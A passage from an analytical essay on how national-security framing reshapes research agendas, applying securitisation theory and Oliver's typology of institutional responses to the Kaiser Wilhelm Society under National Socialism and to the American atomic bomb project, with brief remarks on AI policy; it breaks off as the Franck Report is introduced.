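# How national-security framing changes AI research agendas and institutions

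## How a security mission can change what researchers do

National-security framing means presenting a research field chiefly as a matter of national security or prestige. Governments have framed physics, cryptography and, most recently, artificial intelligence this way, and scientists and company executives have sometimes done so too. The field then tends to get new money and new rules. In response, people in the field may change their research agenda (the questions on which they spend money and staff) and their norms (their written and unwritten rules about openness, collaboration, acceptable funders and acceptable uses).

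Historians and political scientists disagree about how much researchers change their work to serve a security mission and how much they were already moving toward that work. This section compares nine cases, from German science under National Socialism to the AI companies of 2026. It uses a theory from political science of how an issue becomes a security matter and a scale from organisation studies of how institutions respond to outside pressure.

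### Securitisation

The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international-relations scholars whose best-known statement is a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They argue that somebody has to make an issue a security issue, largely by talking, and that danger alone is not enough. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from a beginners' textbook, describes how this happens. A speaker with enough standing, usually a politician or an official, claims that something people value faces a threat to its existence. The speaker stresses the urgency, warns that delay will make everything else irrelevant, and offers a way out. If an audience accepts the claim, its acceptance permits exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not have tolerated.

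In the theory, the audience decides whether securitisation succeeds. If the audience refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". President François Hollande's audience did not refuse when he told the French, after the Paris attacks of November 2015, that their country was at war. He also ordered a state of emergency that gave the security forces controversial domestic powers.

The threat can still be real. The Islamic State group did carry out attacks, as E-IR points out, and the theory concerns how people came to treat those attacks as acts of war. Likewise, someone can believe that advanced AI is very dangerous and still ask who called it a security matter and what the label then permitted.

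Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives an AI example that fits the scheme well. The United States (the speaker) presents Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat to European firms, publics and policymakers (the audience). The exceptional measures would be the kind states already impose on commercial AI for strategic reasons, such as export controls, investment restrictions and visa rules for skilled workers. Max thinks it uncertain whether this securitising move will persuade its audience, because many Europeans have commercial ties to Chinese suppliers and good first-hand experience of the technology, which may outweigh an abstract warning.

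The example also shows why it helps to distinguish security framing from securitisation. Security framing is an attempt that anyone with a public platform can make, but whether it results in securitisation depends on other people.

The theory does not explain how an institution behaves once the framing has succeeded. Guo and Zhang (2026) make this complaint about AI policy in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They measured which words tend to occur close together in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, published from 2023 to 2025. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that each government responds to the same concern according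 to its own administrative habits, so that Europe ends up certifying products while China supervises content. Word patterns in policy documents are weak evidence of conduct, but it does seem right that knowing AI has become a security matter is not enough to predict what a given government or laboratory will do about it.

Another gap in the theory is that it makes the outcome depend entirely on whether the audience accepts the claim. A university can think the claim is nonsense and still comply because it needs the grant.

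### Four routes from framing to behaviour

A security framing can reach a researcher's desk in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence behind.

The most familiar route is patronage, which is influence over research that comes from paying for it and needs no threats. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, a draft conference paper about scientific collaboration with China, treats modern public funding as a descendant of personal patronage, in which the funder supplies resources and, in return, keeps a claim on the terms of their use. This route should leave plenty of written evidence in budgets, contracts, grant conditions and job advertisements. Topics should also grow when the money arrives and shrink when it goes. If a topic continues to thrive after losing its military funder, money was probably not the only influence on it.

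Unlike funding, legal restrictions can bind people the state does not pay. They include export controls, visa refusals, compulsory prepublication review (submitting a paper to a government body before it appears) and many of the rules known as research security, which aim to keep foreign governments from exploiting publicly funded research. Laws take effect on specific dates and cover specific work, so their effects are easier to look for than those of funding. If a rule caused a change, the change should come after the rule and be larger in the work it covers than in related work it does not cover.

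Wagner tried roughly this kind of test. If research-security policy had scared people away from sensitive work with China, computer science and engineering should have lost more of their international co-authorship than nursing or dentistry. Instead, the health fields and psychology lost the most, and the fields closest to military use lost the least. Her explanation is that researchers will tolerate considerable difficulty to keep a valuable partner but not a marginal one. The draft is rough in places. For example, it describes growth from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million as a 54 per cent increase, when the number more than doubled. The direction of the finding therefore deserves more trust than its size.

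When research becomes secret, the main evidence is usually a lack of publications. Researchers who used to publish in journals stop, and outsiders can no longer check or criticise the work. Archives may later open and show what was done, sometimes after decades. Until then, it is hard to tell whether people in a field stopped publishing because the work became secret or because they lost interest.

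The last route is the researchers' own initiative. They may believe that the threat is real and want to help. They may also see the state's mission as a way to get a bigger laboratory or political influence. Historians of National Socialist Germany use the term self-mobilisation for scientists who offered their work to the state before anyone ordered them to. A letter or unsolicited proposal that predates any order or funding is much better evidence of this than later recollections. Scientists have strong reasons to remember coercion if their side lost a war or their project became an embarrassment, and to remember conviction if the project succeeded.

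In practice, the routes overlap. A physicist who writes an enthusiastic proposal to a military funder may be a patriot, or may know what military funders like to read, or both. The order of events often helps to distinguish these motives.

### Oliver's scale of responses

In 1991 the organisation theorist Christine Oliver published a scale of what organisations do when outsiders press them to conform. Earlier work in her field had mostly asked why organisations come to resemble one another. Oliver's interest was in how much room they have to push back. Gutiérrez Rincón, in *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands*, sets out her five responses, which run from the most passive to the most active:

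- **Acquiesce:** go along with the demand, whether by habit, by imitation or by deliberate compliance. A university adopts a funder's new form for declaring foreign partners because every other university has.
- **Compromise:** meet part of the demand and bargain over the rest. A laboratory accepts a defence contract once it has won the right to publish the results.
- **Avoid:** arrange matters so that the need to conform does not arise. A research group keeps its sensitive collaboration and describes the work in civilian language.
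- **Defy:** reject the demand openly. Harvard and MIT resisted the Trump administration's pressure campaign early, and Washington Monthly's *How Universities Won Their Battle With Trump* (2026) credits them with giving other universities cover to follow. (That was not a national-security dispute, but it shows the type.)
- **Manipulate:** change the demand, or the body that makes it. A company lobbies to rewrite the rule before it takes effect.

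Some evidence supports the example of avoidance. Wagner compared titles and abstracts of computer science papers from before and after 2018, which she treats as the turning point in policy. In papers with at least one Chinese institution, words such as "surveillance" and "jamming" became rarer, while worldwide they became more common. Use of words such as "agriculture" and "education" increased much faster than elsewhere. She thinks researchers were redescribing their work to keep it out of trouble, which may be true. But as a group, the military-sounding terms on her list rose faster in the China-linked papers than in the rest, mainly because of a boom in papers on drones. Only a cluster of the terms fell. She also leaves open whether the research itself changed along with the words. If it did, some of these researchers were acquiescing, and their abstracts described their work accurately.

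Oliver also predicted that an organisation's response to outside pressure would depend on five things: why the outside body wants conformity, who that body is, what it demands, how it enforces the demand, and how uncertain and interconnected the organisation's environment is. For research under a security mission, what matters most is how heavily the organisation depends on the body applying the pressure, and whether that body can use the law or has to rely on example and persuasion. A laboratory that gets most of its income from one ministry, under a statute with penalties, can do little but acquiesce.

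The scale treats an organisation as a single actor with a single will, a weakness that Gutiérrez Rincón discusses at length. Later theorists, including Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos, added internal factions, arguing that an organisation's response depends partly on which groups within it already side with the demand. Gutiérrez Rincón considers this a useful refinement of Oliver's model and notes that nobody has tested the refined version as a whole. The refinement seems hard to do without when studying research institutions. A company's management may sign a contract that its engineers petition against, and a professional association may hold a position that half of its members reject. In such cases, a label such as "compromise" describes the outcome of the dispute but not who was on which side.

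### Why adjustment is hard to prove

Suppose a laboratory spends 20 per cent of its budget on a military problem before a government declares the field vital to national security, and 50 per cent afterwards. The declaration may have caused only part of the increase, because the field may have been changing anyway. If the laboratory would have reached 40 per cent without the declaration because the problem had become scientifically exciting, then the security framing accounts for 10 percentage points of the increase and the science for the other 20. Nobody can observe this counterfactual agenda, so every claim about the effect of security framing includes a guess about it. This applies to the historian Paul Forman's distortion thesis, which holds that military funding turned American physics away from the questions it would otherwise have pursued.

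The guess is harder when researchers may share the state's aim. Somebody who already fears the enemy needs no pressure to work on radar, but from the outside looks the same as a colleague who gave in to pressure. Oliver's first category does not separate the two cases, since an organisation can acquiesce to something it already wanted. Commercial interest also makes the guess harder, because it often leads to the same choices as the security mission. An AI company that stops publishing its methods pleases officials who worry about foreign rivals, and it also keeps those methods from its competitors. A company may sell to a defence ministry because it has accepted the ministry's view of the world, or because it wants the revenue.

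Publication figures alone cannot show whether security rules reduced international collaboration, and they can mislead. Suppose scientists in a hypothetical country publish 100 papers a year, 25 of them with foreign co-authors, and some years later publish 200, 40 of them with foreign co-authors. The international share has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, and a reader who knew of new security rules might blame them, although the number of international papers rose. Wagner argues that something similar explains much of the fall in China's international share after 2018, because Chinese scientists' purely domestic output grew faster than their work with foreigners. She acknowledges that her data omit classified research and collaborations that scientists were too frightened to begin, and that she cannot separate the effect of policy from that of the pandemic or China's own growth.

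One can only estimate the agenda researchers would have followed without the pressure, and each of the four ways to do so is imperfect. Looking at what the institution did before the pressure began ignores changes that were coming anyway. Comparing it with similar institutions works only if they escaped the pressure, which is unlikely when a whole country is at war. Looking at what it did after the pressure lifted is also unreliable, because a laboratory that has spent ten years and a great deal of money on one kind of equipment does not return to its old questions the day the contract ends. Private papers in which people described at the time the work they would have preferred are probably the best evidence where they exist, but they tend to exist for famous people.

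### Five questions for every case

Given all this, it makes sense to ask the same things of each case and to see which answers travel together.

1. **Who paid?** This measures dependence, and it matters whether the state was the only possible funder or one of several.
2. **What did the state ask for?** Sometimes it issued an order. Sometimes it asked for very little, and the institution guessed the rest.
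3. **What would refusal have cost?** The price can run from a lost grant to a prison cell. Compliance when refusal was cheap says much more about the institution's own wishes than compliance under threat.
4. **What changed?** The answer may concern the agenda, the norms, or only the wording of the proposals, and it may be that nothing changed.
5. **Who objected, and with what result?**

The fifth question, about objectors, matters more than it may seem to. An objector worked in the same field under the same pressure, wanted to do something else and said so, which is about the best evidence in the record of what researchers would have done without that pressure. The evidence is still weak, because people who object are unusual, and some could object because they had tenure, a private income or another job waiting. Quiet compliance leaves hardly any documents, so a case with a famous dissenter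 can look more contested than it was.

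## The Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism

When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germany's most important scientific institution was the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran 29 research institutes outside the universities. The state, private industry and leading scientists had set it up in 1911 so that good researchers could work in first-rate laboratories without having to teach. Its institutes covered physics, metals and leather as well as law and art history. The physicist Max Planck was its president from 1930 to 1937.

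The Society had both public and private funding. Private donors paid for most of the early institutes, and the state stepped in when inflation after the First World War dried up their donations, according to Ash's *Ressourcenaustausche* (2015). Hachtmann's *Die Kaiser-Wilhelm-Gesellschaft 1933 bis 1945* puts the public share of the Society's income at about two thirds in 1933. His *Eng mit dem NS-System verwoben* (2008) lists the education and food ministries as the largest public funders under the dictatorship, followed by the air ministry, the Army Ordnance Office, the Foreign Office and the SS. Industry also continued to fund the Society.

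### The charge of pacifism

In December 1933 Theodor Vahlen, a former Nazi regional leader who now ran science policy in the Prussian education ministry, wrote Planck an angry letter about the imminent closure of the Society's Institute for Fibre Chemistry. He claimed that the Society had abandoned its military duties under the influence of pacifists. Planck rejected this "most emphatically". He replied that the Society's head office had kept in constant touch with the defence ministry about military research even while the Treaty of Versailles restricted such research in Germany, though "in the most discreet manner".

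Planck was answering a dangerous accusation and had reason to exaggerate, but archival evidence supports his account. Hachtmann finds that almost every institute with relevant expertise had taken part in illegal weapons research since the mid-1920s. Army officers in civilian clothes had brought the money to the head office. It is therefore hard to blame the dictatorship for the Society's military work, which had resumed in 1926 under a parliamentary republic, when directors could refuse it without risking being sent to a concentration camp.

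The Society's leaders also practised self-mobilisation, seeking to do more than the new government had yet organised. A clear example came late in 1933, when the steel magnate Albert Vögler, already the dominant figure on the Society's governing bodies, called for the revival of a First World War foundation for military science and for a scientific "general staff" to speed up rearmament. The government largely adopted the idea in 1937, when it created the Reich Research Council.

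### The dismissals and the "tree in the wind"

The law of 7 April 1933 removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service. The Society applied it mainly at institutes that the state financed, and less consistently where industry or private donors paid. Ash gives a total of 104 scientists who lost their posts under this law and later measures, 92 of them on racial grounds and 12 for their politics. (The Max Planck Society's *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism*, an account by the successor organisation, says 126, but it seems to include office staff.)

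Losses varied widely between institutes. Fritz Haber's Institute for Physical Chemistry, which had developed poison gas in the First World War, lost 24 researchers. Haber, who was of Jewish descent, was exempt from dismissal as a war veteran but resigned anyway. The Institute for Breeding Research dismissed nobody because it had never hired a Jewish scientist.

Planck went to see Hitler on 16 May 1933 to warn him of the damage, but achieved nothing. The same day, the geneticist Curt Stern wrote to the director of his institute that he and his wife found it terribly hard to leave Germany, and that he had always felt German.

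Planck described his policy as behaving "like a tree in the wind", bending where this was unavoidable and straightening up when the pressure eased. Friedrich Glum, who ran the head office until 1937, called it "self-coordination". The regime used *Gleichschaltung*, or coordination, to mean bringing every organisation in the country into line, and Glum wanted the Society to do this to itself before others did. *The Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism* (Heim, Sachse and Walker) quotes an earlier study that found the results ambivalent, with the Society sometimes going to great trouble to get round a rule and sometimes obeying with great care.

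The head office was selective about whom it helped. It lobbied behind the scenes for Haber and two other eminent directors, Max Bergmann and Carl Neuberg, but dropped the Society's Jewish senators and patrons. Among them was Fritz Mannheimer, a banker who had saved a good part of the Society's assets during the great inflation. In December 1937 the aerodynamicist Ludwig Prandtl asked for help for a former colleague, Otto Flachsbart, whom the authorities had forced into retirement because his wife was Jewish. Ernst Telschow, Glum's successor, replied that in view of the "state of affairs" an appeal to the minister would be "completely hopeless". Telschow may have been right about the minister, but Hachtmann draws attention to his wording, which presents persecution as an ordinary administrative constraint.

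Telschow was much better than Glum at dealing with the new rulers. In October 1933 Glum published a rapturous newspaper article about Hitler's "national revolution", but it did not help him, because they did not want a conservative intellectual commenting on their movement as though he stood above it. Telschow, a chemist who had spent the 1920s running his father's bakery business, joined the Nazi Party in spring 1933 and never published a political opinion. As general secretary he cultivated the officials who controlled money and materials. The Society gave several of them seats on its governing bodies, including the dominant figures in the education and food ministries and Hermann Göring's deputy in the air force.

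Hachtmann says that the Society in effect "negotiated with itself", as it had done since before its foundation. On Oliver's scale of responses, this comes closer to manipulation than to acquiescence, because the Society invited those who were putting pressure on it onto its board.

### Why "Aryan physics" is the wrong place to look

The best-known story about science under Hitler concerns "Aryan physics", a campaign by a few physicists, including the Nobel laureate Johannes Stark, against modern theories that they considered Jewish. This story alone reflects rather well on the Society. In the autumn of 1933 Stark planned to dissolve the Society and absorb it into state institutes of his own. Two years later Bernhard Rust, the education minister, wanted to bring it under a Reich academy of research. The Society fended off both plans, chiefly because Vögler intervened.

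But Vögler also wanted a scientific general staff for rearmament. An institution that keeps cranks out of its physics can still make that physics available to the war ministry.

In *Collaborative relations and irresponsible purity*, Walker (2024) describes the historian Herbert Mehrtens's 1980 argument that National Socialism could absorb science in two forms. The first was the ideological science of the "Aryan" movements, which sometimes attacked the foundations of a discipline. The second left a discipline's theories intact but enlisted it for "national tasks" on behalf of "the people". Earlier historians had noticed ideology only in the first form, whose advocates were vocal for a few years and then lost ground. Mehrtens thought the second was just as ideological, because "the people" included only those whose race and conduct the regime accepted.

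From 1936, when the government's Four-Year Plan began to prepare the economy for war, scientists could use their work on national tasks to gain more autonomy. A scientist improving an alloy that the air force needed, for example, had a good argument for more staff and for being left alone by the local Nazi Party.

Sometimes scientists had to do very little for the regime. In 1935 the geneticists Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky and Hans Stubbe dropped small hints in a medical journal that their research mattered for "racial hygiene", the German term for eugenics. Neither belonged to the Nazi Party or experimented on people, and Ash thinks such hints may have been enough to protect their funding. In cases like these, the framing may have changed how scientists described their research without changing what they studied.

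The Society's total income barely grew at first, from 5.3 million Reichsmarks in 1933 to 5.7 million in 1936, but then climbed to 14.7 million in 1943. Hachtmann describes growth of more than 20 per cent a year from 1937 to 1943, though the figures in his own table give about 12 per cent. Measuring from 1933 also exaggerates the growth, because that year was close to the bottom of the Depression. The Society had taken in almost 10 million in 1927, a level it did not pass again until 1939. Part of the rise was therefore recovery, and the wartime peak was about 50 per cent above the best year of the Weimar Republic.

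The official budgets that Hachtmann compiled for different kinds of institute say more about the research agenda (in thousands of Reichsmarks, for institutes with unbroken accounts):

| Institutes | 1929/30 | 1932/33 | 1937 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and technical sciences | 2,299 | 1,727 | 2,434 | 3,890 |
| Biology and medicine | 1,312 | 1,256 | 1,302 | 1,420 |
| Humanities and law | 757 | 637 | 673 | 741 |
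| Breeding research (plants) | 207 | 243 | 853 | 1,576 |

Plant breeding grew the most, because the regime wanted Germany to feed itself and settle the East. The breeding institute developed crop varieties for the harsh climate of the occupied territories. From 1944 it also ran a station at Auschwitz that bred plants for rubber and used women from the camp as forced labourers.

These figures leave out money that the Society kept off the books. In 1938 an SS officer on the board of the metals institute offered the institute a considerable sum from fines on companies that had broken customs and currency rules. The board was delighted and decided that the gift must never appear in the official budget. Hachtmann estimates from his samples that the real budgets of war-related institutes were up to 30 per cent higher than the official ones.

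During the war, privileges mattered more to the Society than money. In March 1942 Vögler, by then its president, made an agreement with the head of army armaments that exempted all its staff from military service.

### The army and the uranium project

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons. Lise Meitner, Hahn's long-standing colleague, had fled Germany that July. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split.

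German physicists mobilised themselves, telling the government about the military possibilities of nuclear fission before it asked. In April 1939, a colloquium at the University of Göttingen prompted two of its physicists, Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle, to inform the education ministry. Two days after the colloquium, Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote from Hamburg to the Army Ordnance Office, which did not reply until August.

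The state began giving orders when war broke out in September 1939. The Army Ordnance Office took over fission research and put the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics under its own authority, with the army physicist Kurt Diebner as administrative director. Abraham Esau, who had organised the first fission research group for the Reich Research Council, protested that fission was too recent a discovery to justify this, but the army ignored him. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues decided to use the war to benefit physics, reversing the official slogan, "We must make use of physics for warfare".

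By early 1942 the army had concluded that nuclear fission would not help decide the war. It gave the institute back to the Society, and the Reich Research Council took over the project. The military still funded the work at about nine institutes, whose directors largely set their own aims. None of the institutes achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, although fear of the German work had helped start the Allied bomb project.

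Heisenberg later said that he had mentioned the bomb to Hitler only casually so that Hitler would not order a great effort to build one. His other reason was that a huge project that produced nothing could have had "extremely disagreeable consequences" for the physicists. He recalled both reasons after Germany had lost the war, but the second is easier to believe because it flatters him less.

The army controlled the physics institute for little more than two years, and the physicists continued working on the same problem after it left. This suggests that army control was not the reason they had kept working on it, though they were not necessarily free to stop. The army had drafted many physicists by then, and a younger man without a war-related project risked being drafted too. Walker reports Mehrtens's harsher view that theoretical physicists offered the leadership a grand new energy technology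 because their work had no obvious use.

### The Institute for Anthropology

The Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics opened in Berlin in 1927 under Eugen Fischer. After the change of government, its prominent Catholic eugenicist, Hermann Muckermann, had to leave. In June 1933 Fischer reported that the institute was "fully and completely" at the new state's disposal. He was not yet a party member, and some people had denounced him to the authorities.

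Arthur Gütt, who ran public health in the interior ministry, protected Fischer and explained why in a letter to the food minister. He wrote that no other institute was as good as Fischer's, and that the state needed its staff to train doctors to carry out the sterilisation law of July 1933. Fischer was also famous abroad. If the government broke with him, people might think that he disapproved of its racial policy and that the policy contradicted science. (Ash dates the letter to May 1933 in his text and May 1934 in his notes. The later date fits better, because the letter refers to the July 1933 law.)

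The letter shows what the regime stood to lose if Fischer refused to cooperate. The government valued his reputation and would have been embarrassed to lose it. He cooperated fully, though he could probably have withheld some of his cooperation at less risk than an unknown assistant.

The institute trained SS doctors and judges for the courts that ordered sterilisations. Its staff wrote reports on people's ancestry and on candidates for forced sterilisation. In 1942 Otmar von Verschuer succeeded Fischer. His former student Josef Mengele, a camp doctor at Auschwitz, sent him blood samples and specimens from people murdered there. The Reich Research Council approved Mengele's research on twins, and the German Research Foundation paid for it.

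Heim and colleagues write that the state removed the rules that had protected people from scientists, but did not force the scientists to carry out criminal research. German biomedical researchers came to think it legitimate to experiment on anyone the regime had excluded from the national community.

Money does not seem to have been the main attraction. The budgets of the biological and medical institutes, including this one, hardly rose between 1929 and 1944. Those figures combine eight institutes, so the anthropologists may have done better than the average. Still, only the regime could give them political influence and access to human subjects who were unable to refuse.

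### The inquiry, the apology and the dispute

After the war the Allies made the Society change its name, and it became the Max Planck Society. Telschow stayed on as general secretary until 1960. The organisation celebrated its predecessor's Nobel Prizes and encouraged the belief that basic research had been remote from politics. Most of the scientists it had expelled never came back, and when they claimed compensation, the head office disputed or delayed their claims. In 1986 the Free University of Berlin decided to put a plaque on the former anthropology building about what had happened there, but the Max Planck Society refused to share responsibility for the text.

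Historians, journalists and especially the biochemist Benno Müller-Hill kept investigating. Müller-Hill's book *Murderous Science* traced the connection between the institutes and Auschwitz. In 1997 the Max Planck Society's president, Hubert Markl, appointed a commission under two outside historians, Reinhard Rürup and Wolfgang Schieder, with access to all the archives. Some members thought the organisation was damaging its own reputation. At a conference in 2001, Markl said that disclosing guilt was the most honest form of apology. He apologised to survivors of the twin experiments, and for the Max Planck Society having done so little for so long to uncover the history.

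The commission's research programme contradicted the most favourable earlier history. In *Surviving the Swastika* (1993), Kristie Macrakis had argued that the Society met the regime's measures with "accommodation and passive opposition". She pointed out that basic biology survived there, that scientists barred from universities could find a place there, and that the Society came through nazification more intact than the universities. She conceded "some complicity" during the war.

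Heim and colleagues summarise the programme's conclusions as three replies. First, the Society did defend its autonomy, but any institution would have, and this was not passive opposition. Second, it successfully pursued its own aims and prospered, rather than merely surviving. Third, it was an integral part of a system of domination that led to war and genocide.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Basic biology did survive, and the Society did keep Stark out. They disagree about whether this counts as opposition. One reasonable test is whether defending its autonomy ever led the Society to withhold something the regime badly wanted. The record in weapons research, plant breeding and racial science suggests it did not, so the programme has the stronger argument.

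Heim, Sachse and Hachtmann each directed the programme at some point, so none of them is an outside judge of it. But the Max Planck Society funded the programme, and any bias this created would probably favour a milder verdict.

### Two explanations

Ash's explanation is that science and politics served as "resources for each other". These resources include money, staff, laboratories and equipment, as well as the prestige that a famous professor confers on a policy. When a regime changes, he argues, both sides renegotiate the exchange. This account replaces the old picture of innocent science in the hands of wicked politicians, and it closely fits Gütt's letter about Fischer.

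A weakness of the theory is that nearly anything can count as a resource. When a reviewer, Arne Schirrmacher, asked what would not be one, Ash answered that only the particular situation can decide. If so, the historian identifies the resources after seeing what was exchanged. Glum offered the regime a great deal of ideological enthusiasm and got nothing for it, while Telschow offered discretion and got free access to the ministries. The theory can describe both outcomes but would not have predicted either.

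Hachtmann also objects that describing the relationship as an exchange ignores the convictions of the Society's leaders. Planck was sincerely indignant when Vahlen called the Society pacifist. He and most of its other leaders had grown up under the Kaiser with a high regard for the army, and they shared some of the regime's aims regardless of what they got in return.

Mehrtens's idea of "irresponsible purity" is more useful because it leads to a specific prediction. As Walker presents it, representatives of a discipline such as mathematics define it entirely by its research results. They therefore feel entitled to pursue its interests with whoever holds power, and they treat moral questions as outside their responsibility unless productivity suffers. If that is right, they would protest persecution only when they lose a valuable colleague to it. This is close to what the head office did when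 it lobbied for Haber, Bergmann and Neuberg.

Mehrtens's idea of purity explains Fischer and Vögler less well, because they did not pretend to stand above politics. It also cannot explain why scientists took specimens from a death camp, the worst of what happened. Mehrtens thought of purity as the ordinary self-image of the mathematical sciences, and scientists in other countries presumably shared it without doing such things.

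### What the dictatorship accounts for

Coercion explains a good deal of the early record. The dismissals followed a law, and the Society could not have defied it by keeping everyone on the public payroll. Fear also helps explain why hardly anyone protested in public. Adolf Morsbach, one of Glum's deputies, sought an alliance with the leader of the Nazi stormtroopers on 30 June 1934, the day Hitler had that leader arrested. Morsbach spent six weeks in Dachau and came back "a completely broken man". He had backed the wrong faction rather than refused to do research, but that distinction is unlikely to have reassured his colleagues.

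The dictatorship also created the opportunities. It started the war, lifted the protection of experimental subjects and filled the camps.

The illegal weapons research of the 1920s, Vögler's general staff, Harteck's letter and Fischer's offer all came before any order, so orders cannot account for them. Rürup concluded that "not a few researchers" had tried to use the political system for their own goals, roughly the reverse of what they claimed after 1945.

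The Max Planck Society names Hahn, Planck and the physicist Max von Laue among the sceptics who stopped appearing in public and avoided any clash with the government. Quiet withdrawal was therefore possible, at least for famous men. Those who withdrew could still cooperate a great deal. Hahn, for example, was among the scientists whom the army invited to the first meeting of its uranium project.

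Haber's resignation was the clearest refusal, and it meant giving up his institute. The authorities chose his two successors mainly for their politics, which was unusual in the Society. Planck could have taken this as a reason to stay in office, since worse people would replace anyone who left. That argument is somewhat persuasive for 1933, when the Society's leaders were trying to keep Stark out, but it does not explain why they also volunteered to help with rearmament.

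## The atomic bomb project and the scientists who objected

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which might split other atoms in a chain reaction. A French paper of April 1939 convinced many physicists that such a reaction was possible and helped prompt German physicists' letters to their government that month. Leo Szilard, a jobless Hungarian refugee in New York, had tried to keep such results out of print. He failed, but a year later American physicists were censoring their own work on fission without government orders.

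### Physicists censor themselves

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the episode from private papers and interviews. When Szilard first proposed secrecy in early 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He considered publication basic to scientific morality but agreed to go along with a majority.

By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a workable plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

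Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team did not believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. The French might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. A mistaken press report had also led them to think that an American group had already announced the French team's main result. They published, and Columbia gave up its attempt at secrecy.

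After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act on secrecy, but the only response, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

Some physicists were already withholding papers. Szilard had held back his calculations for a nuclear reactor, and Fermi, though he lost his temper at the idea of secrecy, had not published his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with bombs published a step towards making plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee he chaired. The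 committee released harmless papers and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected these to be published eventually with their original dates. Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis", although the United States did not enter the war for another 18 months.

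The scientists ran this prepublication review without the state, a clear case of self-mobilisation. Their secrecy may have affected the German project. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. A stronger claim is probably not justified, since the German army never committed to the industrial effort a bomb required. The scientists withheld only particular measurements and methods, and Badash (1986) describes the idea of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939.

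### The army's compartments

In 1942 the army took over the work as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. It spent about two billion dollars, which no other funder could have supplied, and imposed its own form of secrecy, compartmentalisation, in which each worker learned only what the job required. Many employees did not know they were making a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

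Breit's committee had kept results from outsiders but let the physicists who needed them keep reading one another's work. The army restricted communication among the physicists as well. It ordered younger scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the project's main centre for reactor research, to meet only in twos and threes, but they held seminars anyway (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*).

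Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start the secrecy, was complaining by 1943 that the Americans had taken compartmentalisation too far. The army also had doubts about him. The New York Review of Books recounts that in August 1940 a military intelligence officer advised against employing Szilard or Fermi on secret work and described Szilard as "very pro-German".

### Why the work went on

Many scientists had joined the project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that he would not. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote some 40 years later, he recalled hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though he admitted that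 he might not have the exact words.

Leaving the project was possible but unpleasant. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat refuted it, partly by showing that the agents had invented conversations. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues could not learn from his example.

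Rotblat later described the reasons his colleagues gave him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought these people, who at least had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. His ranking is based on conversations rather than a survey, but other evidence supports parts of it. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

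The project's managers were also reluctant to stop once the work was under way. In March 1945 Groves told the Under Secretary of War that flinching from using the bomb would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. They agreed that they would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

The war with Japan explains the government's conduct better than the scientists'. As early as May 1943, the committee overseeing the project leaned towards a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because it thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Germany's defeat therefore did little to weaken these officials' case for the bomb. But scientists who had joined to deter a German bomb lost their original reason for working on the project, since nobody thought Japan could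 build one. At Los Alamos in 1945, they could find a new reason to continue, or be too busy to look for one.

### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. A Chicago group led by the physicist James Franck responded with a report dated 11 June. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch was its main author, and Szilard was one of the group's seven members.

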